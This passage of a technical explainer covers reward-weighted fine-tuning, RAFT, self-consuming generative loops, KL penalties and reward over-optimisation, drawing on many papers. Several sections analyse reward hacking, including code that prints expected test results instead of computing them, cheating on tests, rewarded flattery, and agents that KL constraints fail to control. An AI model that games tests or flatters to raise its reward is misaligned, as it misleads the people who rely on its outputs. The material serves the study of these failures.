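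Random text can protect a model's ability to count objects in a picture, even though these anchors never pass through the part of the network that processes images. Kumar and colleagues argue that an anchor needs to detect changes in the parameters, but need not resemble the ability at risk. If a parameter change that would harm counting also changes the model's predictions on random text, the penalty resists it. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, the drift on another ability is at most the anchor loss multiplied by a transfer coefficient. The coefficient measures how strongly the parameter changes made in training affect the ability relative to the anchors. If one of these changes affects the ability but not the predictions on random text, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

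A small experiment with the same ingredients as the toy problem of Shenfeld and colleagues supports this account. Training a network with reinforcement learning to tell even digits from odd ones cut its accuracy at classifying clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. The best of twelve ways of restricting how the parameters moved kept that accuracy at about 54%. Replaying real pictures of clothing kept it at 86.6%, and using random inputs instead kept it at 86.4%.

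Most of the results on large models come from single runs, although repeating one configuration with three random seeds did not change the conclusions. According to the theory in *CFA*, random anchors can prevent accidental damage to unrelated abilities, but they can't protect a closely related ability when the new task requires a change that conflicts with it. To protect that ability, the penalty has to include examples of it.

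## Repeating the procedure with fresh samples

After training on one batch of samples, a developer can draw another batch from the updated policy, score it and train again. The new samples show what the policy does now, so they can reveal mistakes that would not appear in samples from the base model. But each round's target stays close to the model that produced that round's samples, which after the first round is the updated policy rather than the base.

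### How the weights compound

If every round fits its target exactly, the first produces a policy proportional to π0(y) · w(y). The second multiplies this by w(y) again, and after k rounds the policy is

π_k(y) = π0(y) · w(y)^k / Z_k,

where Z_k makes the probabilities sum to one. The base model's probability still appears once, while the weight now appears k times. The table follows the four-output example, with the raw reward as the weight.

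| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.435 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.115 | 0.613 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.281 | 0.456 | 0.188 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.598 | 0.338 | 0.908 | 1.37 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.948 | 1.72 | 8.01 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.973 | 2.12 | 17.9 |
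| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | infinite |

An output gains probability in a round only if its reward is above the policy's current average. C therefore grows for five rounds, until the average passes 0.9, and then shrinks. KL(π‖π0) can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats, because the base gave D a probability of 1/20. KL(π0‖π), the better predictor of forgetting, has no upper limit and eventually grows by about one nat per round.

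With exponential weights, k rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the β = 0.1 target from earlier. The five rounds make much better use of their samples, because each has an effective sample size of at least 698 out of 1,000, compared with 164 for a single round at β = 0.1.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated reward weighting converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability and the model can represent any distribution. They demonstrate this with an agent crossing four rooms to reach a goal, averaging results over 100 random starting policies. Losing the starting policy's preferences is desirable for a robot that starts with a random policy, but it means that a fine-tuned language model eventually loses its base model's preferences, except among outputs that tie for the highest reward. The proof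 doesn't cover neural networks, for which Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

### Pass-or-fail tests

Repeating the procedure raises the weights to a power, which doesn't change weights of 0 and 1. After one exact round of filtering, every sample from the policy passes, so a second round discards nothing and KL(π‖π0) stays at −log p, where p is the base model's pass rate.

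This exception holds only if the test always gives the same verdict on the same output. If human raters pass an output only some of the time, its average weight is the fraction of the time they pass it, and that fraction compounds with each round. Raters who pass A 20% of the time, B 50%, C 90% and D always would produce the table above.

Keeping the best of M samples also compounds, because there is always a best sample to select, even when all of them are good. If no samples tie, the best of M outputs from a best-of-M policy is equivalent to the best of M² from the base. Ten exact rounds of best-of-8 would therefore be equivalent to taking the best of about a billion base samples, with a KL divergence from the base of 19.8 nats.

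### The closest policy that always succeeds

Real networks don't fit their targets exactly, even with a perfect test. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a theorem for models that can represent only some distributions. They assume finitely many outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex family of possible policies, and further regularity conditions. Policy-gradient training then converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among those in the family that always succeed. The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the current policy and finding the policy in the family that best fits the filtered distribution. Repeated filtering with likelihood training alternates between the same two steps.

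The stories set in Paris or Tokyo illustrate what this guarantees. The model still chooses the city and the characters' names independently, and a story passes if the names match the city. This time, suppose the base picks each city half the time but French names 60% of the time. Half its stories pass. Successive rounds of filtering and fitting raise the pass rate to 52%, 57%, 72%, 93% and 99.7%. By then, almost every story is set in Paris.

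As the theorem predicts, training has found the closest successful policy that this model can represent. It is 1.20 nats from the base, while always writing about Tokyo would be 1.61. But the filtered base, which the model can't represent, is only 0.69 nats away and keeps 40% of its stories in Tokyo. Repeated filtering can therefore remove a lot of diversity even when the test is perfect, because each round starts from the previous round's imperfect fit. (If the base had also chosen the names evenly, every round would return the base model and the pass rate would stay at 50%. Convergence therefore also requires a start that isn't perfectly balanced.)

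The detailed version of the theorem requires an exponential family, a set of distributions with a geometric property that Shenfeld and colleagues call "e-flat". They acknowledge that the set of policies a neural network can represent generally lacks this property. The theorem also requires every fit to be exact, or the fitting errors to have a finite total over all rounds. Training a network for a limited number of steps on a finite sample guarantees neither. An ordinary language model also cannot give failures a probability of exactly zero, so none of its policies always succeeds.

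The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining a tendency, which also appeared in their experiments with 1–0 Reinforce, a method that trains only on the current policy's correct answers. Even where the theorem holds, it does not establish how far away the closest successful policy is.

### RAFT

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turned the loop into a practical method, reward-ranked fine-tuning. Each round generates K responses to each prompt in a batch, keeps the response to each prompt that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the current policy on the responses it kept. Generation, scoring and training happen separately, so the computer needs to hold only one model in memory at a time, compared with four in the usual implementation of PPO.

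The procedure was tested on LLaMA-7B, which had first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset. Perplexity measures how improbable held-out preferred responses are under the model (lower is better).

| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, K = 8, no penalty | 2.14 | 3.92 |
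| RAFT, K = 8, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.03 | 3.95 |
| RAFT, K = 32, no penalty | 2.29 | 4.03 |

With K = 32 and no penalty, RAFT beat both penalised versions of PPO on both measures. Human judges comparing 100 responses preferred RAFT 66 times and the first PPO model 14 times. However, RAFT had better perplexity than PPO at the same reward only when the reward exceeded about 1.85. RAFT's early rounds changed the model considerably, so Dong and colleagues thought it might not outperform PPO when a developer wants only a slight change.

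RAFT moved the policy much less than the formula for exact rounds predicts. With K = 8, the policy reached a mean reward of 2.14 after 15 to 18 rounds. Picking the best of eight responses from the starting model gave a mean of 2.48, although that average may come from different prompts. So the trained policy probably scored lower than an exact first round would have. One likely reason is that the network fitted each batch only partly. Another is that 18 rounds of 2,048 prompts use fewer than half of the 82,147 available, so the weights could compound only if what the policy learned on some prompts carried over to others.

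Dong and colleagues also found that the variety of words and phrases stayed fairly steady. But they measured this across responses to 4,608 different prompts, and this measurement wouldn't detect a policy that gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

In the penalised version, RAFT ranks responses by

r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π0(y) ),

where π is the current policy and π0 is the model from before the first round. With exact fitting, the loop can settle on a varied policy only if every output the policy still produces has the same penalised reward, since otherwise the ranking would favour some over others. Setting the expression equal to a constant and rearranging gives π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The anchor then keeps its strength however many rounds follow. In the experiments, larger coefficients did keep the policy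 closer to the starting model in KL, at some cost in reward.

### Online reward weighting for flow models

A flow model generates an image by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity, which gives the direction and speed of change at each moment. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) multiply the usual squared error in this velocity by a weight computed from the reward, and keep drawing new training images from the current model. They prove that if each round is fitted exactly, the weights multiply across rounds as in the formula above. If a single image has the highest reward, the model eventually produces only that image.

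Even tiny differences in reward can cause this collapse. In one experiment, a generator of handwritten digits was rewarded by a classifier's confidence that the digit was even, minus its confidence that it was odd. With the experiment's weight of exp(10r), where r is the reward, the probability of an image scoring 1.00 relative to one scoring 0.99 grows by about 10% in every exact round. After 100 such rounds, this ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000, although both images may be good even digits. Without regularisation, the model collapsed at this setting.

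Fan and colleagues prevent this by penalising the Wasserstein-2 distance from the original model. To define this distance, imagine turning one distribution into the other by moving probability from image to image. Its square is the smallest possible average squared distance moved. Unlike KL(π0‖π), it stays finite when the policy drops an output completely. It is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound,

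e^(2L) · ∫ E‖v − v_ref‖² dt,

where v and v_ref are the velocities given by the current and original models, t runs from noise to finished image, and L limits how sharply the original model's velocity can vary between nearby images. The new loss is

w · ‖v − u‖² + α · ‖v − v_ref‖²,

where u is the velocity that leads to the sampled image and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term has the same form as the KL-O penalty from *DPOK*, but here the training points come from the current model's samples. It therefore still applies after the policy has moved away from the original samples. A low penalty doesn't prove the two models are close, since the factor e^(2L) is already about 400 when L is 3.

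In the formula for the regularised loop, the reward and the penalty both accumulate over the rounds. A varied policy can last only if the penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward among the outputs it still produces. The formula doesn't show that training reaches this balance. In experiments on small images rewarded for compressing well, raising α from 0 to 1 reduced both the final reward and the estimated distance from the original model.

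They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on prompts such as "a cat in the sky", with the CLIP score for how well an image matches its prompt as the reward. Their diversity score is the average distance between CLIP's numerical summaries of the generated images. The original model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. (ReFT in the table is a similar method from work on protein structures.)

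| Method | CLIP score | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reward weighting | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty recovered 56% of the diversity that reward weighting had lost, and about a quarter of what the other two methods had lost. Surprisingly, it also raised every CLIP score, perhaps because it made training more stable. Because CLIP also supplied the reward, these scores can't rule out over-optimisation.

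RAFT reduced diversity by more than half here, whereas Dong and colleagues had seen little change. The models, tasks and measurements all differed, and Dong and colleagues' text measures would have missed the textual equivalent of near-identical images for one prompt.

### Retraining on outputs that people choose

The same compounding can happen when nobody intends to fine-tune on a reward. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images per prompt and lets them request a larger version of the one they like. At least one public dataset collects these chosen images, and developers may then train new models on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), assuming that users choose among K outputs with probabilities proportional to exp(r).

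A single round can make an output at most K times as likely, so a small K slows the drift. As K grows, the model after t rounds approaches the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. For any K of two or more, repeated rounds make the model converge to the original model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided the original gave these some probability. In a test on simple two-dimensional data, Ferbach and colleagues capped the reward so that a whole region tied for the highest value, which prevents collapse to a single point.

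They also retrained an image generator ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The reward was the highest probability a classifier assigned to any class, so it did not explicitly favour any of them. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When only a third of the training data were selected images and the rest were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

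Mixing in samples from the original model has a similar effect. If a fraction η of each round's data consists of selected samples and the rest comes from the base, a policy that fits this mixture exactly gives every output at least 1 − η times its base probability. KL(π0‖π) therefore never exceeds −log(1 − η), no matter how many rounds are run. For an even split, this bound is 0.69 nats.

KL(π‖π0) is harder to limit, because the selected part can still concentrate on outputs that were rare under the base. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound that holds only when η is below 1/K. With K = 4 and η = 0.2, the bound is 1.39 nats. Their CIFAR-10 experiment kept 2,500 of every 50,000 images, which suggests K = 20, so the bound would apply only if η were below 5%. They observed stability at η = 1/3, well outside the range their proof covers.

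In the four-output example with raw rewards as weights, an even split between base data and fresh samples settles at a mean reward of 0.602 and a KL(π‖π0) of 0.168 nats, just short of a single round without mixing. With only 20% base data, the mean reward reaches 0.816, slightly below the 0.836 reached after three unmixed rounds. KL(π0‖π) is much lower than after those three rounds, at 0.78 nats instead of 1.48, while KL(π‖π0) is slightly higher, at 1.01 nats instead of 0.95. Mixing therefore mainly helps the model keep probability on outputs the base produced.

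Later papers questioned the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed and honest. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any output with a large enough head start can take over, and preferences shift to match it. Enough reference data makes the loop converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. Even for fairly weak preferences, their general bound on how much one round can magnify differences guarantees this only if selected samples make up less than 1% of the data. The bound covers the worst case, so a much larger share may be safe in practice.

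Reference data also can't correct a bad reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that mixing in a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from malicious users' choices.

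## Whether staying close limits the exploitation of reward errors

Staying close to the base model can limit the damage from errors in the reward, provided the base model seldom produces the outputs that the reward scores too highly.

### A limit on every kind of output

In the target distribution, an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of the largest weight divided by the mean weight, Z, as follows from the formula for q*. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, since a group can't grow by a larger factor than its fastest-growing member. Suppose a model sometimes writes code that prints the expected test results without computing them, and the reward function scores that code highly. If the base model does this once in 10,000 outputs, weighting by the raw rewards in the four-output example can make it at most 2.3 times as common. Filtering can make it at most 1/p times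 as common, where p is the pass rate, or 5 times as common with the filter that passes only C and D.

Limiting the factor by which training can raise an output's probability does little against errors the base model makes often. If a reward model overrates flattery and 30% of the base model's answers are flattering, a limit of 2.3 still lets that share rise to 69%. Filtering also gives no protection on tasks that the base model hardly ever does properly. Suppose it solves a programming problem honestly once in 100,000 attempts and cheats the tests once in 10,000. The filter then accepts 11 outputs in 100,000, of which 10 are cheats, so a model that fits the accepted samples cheats 91% of the time.

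The size of the error matters too. The table adds a fifth output to the four-output example, a worthless exploit that the base produces once in 10,000 times. The columns show the exploit's share of the target distribution when the reward mistakenly scores it 1, 2 or 10. The other outputs keep their scores of 0.2 to 1.

| Weight | Exploit scored 1 | Exploit scored 2 | Exploit scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
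| 1 if r ≥ 0.9, else 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| r | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| exp(r/0.5) | 0.03% | 0.19% | 99.99% |
| exp(r/0.1) | 0.09% | 95% | 100% |

A filter gives every sample above the threshold the same weight, however high its score, while weighting by raw reward raises the exploit's share roughly in proportion to its score. With exponential weights, one large reward error can shift nearly all the probability to the exploit. KL-penalised reinforcement learning has the same optimum as exponential weights with the same β, so the last two rows also apply to it. Training by likelihood therefore adds no protection beyond what comes from choosing weights that don't vary much.

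There is also a formula for what happens to true quality. If v(y) is the real quality of an output, its mean under the target is

(mean of v under the base) + Cov(w, v) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base model's outputs. One exact round improves quality whenever weight and quality tend to rise together among outputs the base already produces. If the weight is the raw reward, and the reward is the quality plus an unrelated error that averages zero, the gain is the variance of v divided by Z, however large the errors are. They do make the weights more uneven, which lowers the effective sample size.

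All of this describes the ideal target, which a trained network may not match. If the longer answers among its training samples score better, the network may learn to write answers longer than any of them.

### What a KL budget allows

A cap on KL(π‖π0) limits only an average, so a policy can reach the cap just by making one rare output much more common. The raw-reward target in the four-output example is 0.191 nats from the base. A policy that produces the exploit 3.8% of the time, and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, is the same distance from the base, even though it produces the exploit about 380 times as often as the base does.

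That is a good way to earn reward only if the exploit's score is high enough. With a score of 1, it would raise the mean reward by only 0.02, less than the 0.178 that the raw-reward target gains at the same distance. With a score of 1,000, the increase would be 38.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out how bad the exploitation of reward errors can get. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

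If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target mean reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Kwa and colleagues construct such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. As t grows, the KL approaches zero. For example, suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so that rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs has a mean reward about 15 higher than the base model's, at a KL of 0.02 nats. The other 999 in every thousand are just like the base model's outputs, so true quality hardly changes.

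Exponential weights don't avoid the problem. When rewards have a heavy tail, the mean weight is infinite for every β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Weighting by the raw reward still gives a target distribution if the mean reward is finite. In the same example, that target produces rewards above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs, which is far more often than the base does but still very rare.

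Filtering can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises without limit. Almost every output that passes such a strict filter has a high score because of error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, quality keeps rising for as long as the base model can produce better outputs. A developer who uses a moderate threshold is at neither extreme, and the factor of 1/p still applies.

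The small-KL theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find one. An output that the base produces once in a trillion samples is very unlikely to appear in a million, and a reinforcement learning algorithm also has to come across it to learn from it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of random token sequences and of texts from a Llama chatbot mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for high-scoring nonsense with a technique for finding adversarial prompts. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts, but its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence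 of 13.35 nats from the chatbot, and its mean reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a better one.

Light tails are not enough if the error depends on quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact except for middling outputs, those between −1 and 1, whose scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling outputs, and a stricter filter eventually stops helping. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. It works out at 1, the top of the middling range, but either way quality stops growing.)

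A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, which is an advantage of pass-or-fail tests. But clipping a reward to bound it has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### How quality changes with distance

Repeating the procedure loosens the limit on each output, because the weights compound. Suppose D, the output with a reward of 1 in the four-output example, is actually worthless, while the rewards of A, B and C are accurate. The table shows exact rounds with the raw reward as the weight.

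| Rounds | Measured reward | True quality | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.435 | 0.385 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.498 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.587 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.570 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.460 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.973 | 0.241 | 73% |

In the early rounds, most of the variation in reward is among A, B and C, where the reward is right. Once the policy seldom produces A or B, most of the variation is between C and D, where the reward is wrong. Quality peaks at the third round and ends up below the base model's. With KL-penalised reinforcement learning, quality also rises and then falls as β shrinks. The optimal policy's quality is 0.484 at β = 0.5, 0.543 at β = 0.25 and 0.472 at β = 0.1.

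Gao and colleagues measured this curve in language models in 2022, with their "gold" reward model judging policies trained on smaller proxies. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π0). They found that the gold reward, counted from its starting value, follows

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n selection, and

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, best-of-n has lost all its gains at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the base. Larger proxies and more preference data made the fall gentler. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

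Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to ruin it. The number of nats that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other, and there is no evidence that either number applies to reward weighting.

Adding an explicit KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as ending the run early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between measured and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the lack of a penalty makes a reward-weighted run that stops early neither more nor less prone to over-optimisation.

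Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors were just independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues agree that the errors probably depend on quality, though they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

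This suggests retraining the reward model between rounds on human judgements of the latest outputs. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting a run into k such stages adds b · d · log k to the final quality. This assumes the constants stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation.

Later measurements mostly concern the same two methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that best-of-n became more prone to over-optimisation when the proxy had less training data or noisier labels. Quality fell from the first increase in n with some proxies, while with others it fell or stagnated and then recovered at large n, which the simple curve doesn't predict. A softer rule, which picks one of the n samples at random but favours higher scores, could match the peak quality of best-of-n, and its quality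 then stayed nearly level. That rule is close to exponential weighting of a small sample, so the result is mildly encouraging for reward weighting with a well-chosen β.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that take images and text as input. In a run with a 2-billion-parameter model, the training reward rose steadily while an independent judge's score fell, and the measured rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. Hacking was even more common among the samples on which the reinforcement learning model outscored a supervised fine-tuned one, so at least some of its apparent advantage was spurious.

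Other work tries to repair the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that rejection sampling, which is filtering without the fine-tuning, also suffers from reward hacking. It retrains the reward model to give pessimistic scores, and selecting summaries with the retrained model worked significantly better. One of the methods in *IR$^3$* (2026) improves the filter used in filtered fine-tuning. It splits a reward into legitimate and exploitable parts, keeps the samples that score high on the first and low on the second, and fine-tunes on them in the ordinary way.

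### Image generators and poorly aligned rewards

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested reward weighting itself. They first checked how well four popular reward models agree with people. They generated 27,500 images from 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt. On prompts that ask for a specific number of objects, BLIP-2 ranked a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt 57% of the time, CLIP 60%, ImageReward 66% and PickScore 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. ImageReward and PickScore were trained on large sets of human preferences.

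Best-of-n selection shows the effect of reward errors without any training. As n rose from 16 to 256, the images that BLIP-2 picked got visibly worse. Every image came from the unmodified generator, so a badly fitted network can't be the cause. Exact best-of-256 is also only about 4.5 nats from the base.

Kim and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt for reward-weighted fine-tuning, kept the 10 with the highest scores and weighted those by their rewards. Keeping 10 of every 100 images can, on its own, make a given kind of image at most 10 times as common. They also added a term meant as a KL penalty and chose the coefficient between 0 and 1 that gave the most improvement. Because they averaged this term over the selected images, it only adds weight to those images, as KL-D does, and doesn't keep the model close to the original generator.

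The fine-tuned models sometimes left out an object, added one that wasn't in the prompt or drew the wrong number of objects. To improve the reward, Kim and colleagues compared each image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs", and lowered the reward when the scores were close. They also combined ImageReward and PickScore. The new reward scored 0.81 on the counting prompts, although they had tuned it lightly on the same benchmark.

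With reward-weighted fine-tuning, the new reward produced about twice as many wins in human comparisons of how well images matched their prompts, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, matching improved more, but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, being the stronger optimiser, did more to improve what the reward mainly measured, which was the match with the prompt. This fits the idea that reward weighting is the more conservative method. However, the reinforcement learning runs kept generating new images during training and used a learning rate 30 times as high. The comparison also didn't match the two methods for distance from the base model, and it used only 30 prompts.

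*PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking in image generators trained by reinforcement learning as unresolved, though it reports that extra rewards during the denoising steps reduce it.

### Is closeness worth wanting?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the base model as a prior to be updated, so for them staying close to it is part of the goal. When they presented this argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, accepted much of it but questioned this part. He thought developers should work out what they actually want and optimise that, and that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". He argued that developers often want the single best answer, with no randomness, and that if they need ten different samples, the reward should favour variety, since closeness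 to web text is an odd way to get it. He still thought a KL term was useful for keeping the policy exploring and for slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

Korbak replied that web text may already reflect human knowledge and values fairly well. In that case, a good reward model is easier to build, because it needs to be accurate only on text similar to what the base produces. A Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly. Another reader disagreed with Christiano more strongly, doubting that people will ever be able to give good feedback on something as hard as whether a model is telling the truth. If so, staying close to existing data is an important defence against optimising bad feedback.

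Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the over-optimisation study, expected that any reasonable way of limiting how much a policy changes would work as long as the change is small. Korbak agreed, but argued that early stopping and similar measures are implicit KL penalties and so still amount to updating a prior.

Korbak suggested that staying close to the base model may be only a means to an end for a system that makes decisions in the world, but may be valuable in itself for a model meant to answer questions from human knowledge. One reader replied that anyone who values diversity should just put it in the objective.

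Staying close to the base model limits the exploitation of reward errors to the extent that the base model behaves well where the reward is wrong. It helps against a cheating program that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts, but hardly at all against flattery, which the base model may have learned from people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. Staying close to a poor reference policy limits how good the new policy can be, while lowering β to allow more distance lets the new policy exploit the reward's errors.

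Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when the base is a Bayesian model predicting what a trusted agent would do, a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent. When the predictor is unsure, it leaves some probability on actions the trusted agent would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that takes the action every time has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the base. A single round of reward weighting with moderate weights would keep the action rare, but many rounds would remove that protection.

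Practice has moved partly in Christiano's direction, since many recipes for reasoning models left out the KL penalty. According to Lambert, regularisation is returning now that models use tools on a large scale, but it is meant to limit drift from the distribution that produced the training samples. The policy can therefore still end up far from its base.

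## Comparisons on image generators

In 2023, the first large comparisons of the two methods on image generators favoured reinforcement learning. By 2026, methods with a weighted loss could reach the same reward dozens of times faster, but the loss had changed to use fresh images and negative weights.

### Substitutes for the likelihood and the KL penalty

The probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image is intractable because many different chains of partly denoised images can end in that image. Both methods therefore need a substitute for this probability.

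Reward weighting keeps the pre-training loss but multiplies the squared error by the weight. This error, averaged over noise levels, gives only a bound on the negative log-likelihood. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* therefore argues that reward weighting has no theoretical justification for diffusion models and maximises the reward only very approximately.

Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) prove a more reassuring result in *Diffusion Controller*. With exponential weights, the weighted loss has the same minimum as ordinary denoising training on images drawn from π*, the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Weighting the base model's images has the same effect as drawing images from π*, and pre-training already relies on the denoising loss to reproduce the distribution of its training images. The approximation can therefore affect how training approaches the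 minimum, but not where the minimum is.

Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as an action. The model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ² and a mean that the network predicts, so the probability of each step is easy to compute. The policy gradient is the average of

r · Σ ∇ log π(next image | current image),

where the sum runs over the steps. The KL divergence between a step of the policy and the same step of the base model is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². *DPOK* proves that these divergences, averaged over the partly denoised images the policy produces, add up to at least KL(π‖π0) for the finished images.

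This bound can be very loose. For example, suppose a toy model draws a number z from a standard normal distribution and outputs z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a second model outputs −z plus the same kind of noise. Their outputs have exactly the same distribution, but the per-step divergence is 200 nats. A per-step penalty therefore also penalizes changes that nobody could detect from the finished images.

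*DPOK* also omits part of the bound's gradient to save computation. Its update penalizes each step for its own departure from the pre-trained model, but not for producing images that lead later steps to depart further. Yang and colleagues' version also penalizes this effect on later steps.

### DPOK's experiments

*DPOK* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time. The four prompts tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition ("A cat and a dog"), counting ("Four wolves in the park") and location ("A dog on the moon"). Both methods used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and both used ImageReward as the reward. In a separate check, ImageReward's choice of the better of two images matched human labellers' choice 86% of the time for colour prompts and 74% of the time for counting prompts.

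Each method used 20,000 images per prompt. For reward weighting, the pre-trained model generated all of them in advance, and the loss combined raw reward weights with the KL-O penalty, which pulls the policy's predictions towards the pre-trained model's. Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 cycles, and in each one the current policy generated ten images and was then trained for five gradient steps.

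Reward-weighted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the ImageReward score on the training prompts, but reinforcement learning raised it more. The reinforcement learning models also scored higher on a separate network that predicts how attractive people find an image. The reward-weighted models sometimes scored below the original model on that network, and their images were often oversaturated. Eight people compared the two methods' images in sets of four, without knowing which model had made them. On average, they preferred reinforcement learning for matching the prompt and for image quality.

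A further experiment, using only the green rabbit prompt, removed the penalties. Reinforcement learning could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without its KL penalty, but achieved both a high reward and a high aesthetic score with it. For reward weighting, the KL-O penalty made the images look better but generally lowered the reward, and a stronger penalty lowered it a lot. The simpler KL-D penalty, which adds a constant to every reward, barely improved the images at any strength and tended to lower the reward. No setting of either penalty gave reward weighting both a high reward and a high aesthetic score.

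*DPOK* attributes the difference to the weakness described earlier, that KL-O applies only to a fixed set of images from the original model, while the penalty in reinforcement learning applies to new images at every update.

### How much the comparison shows

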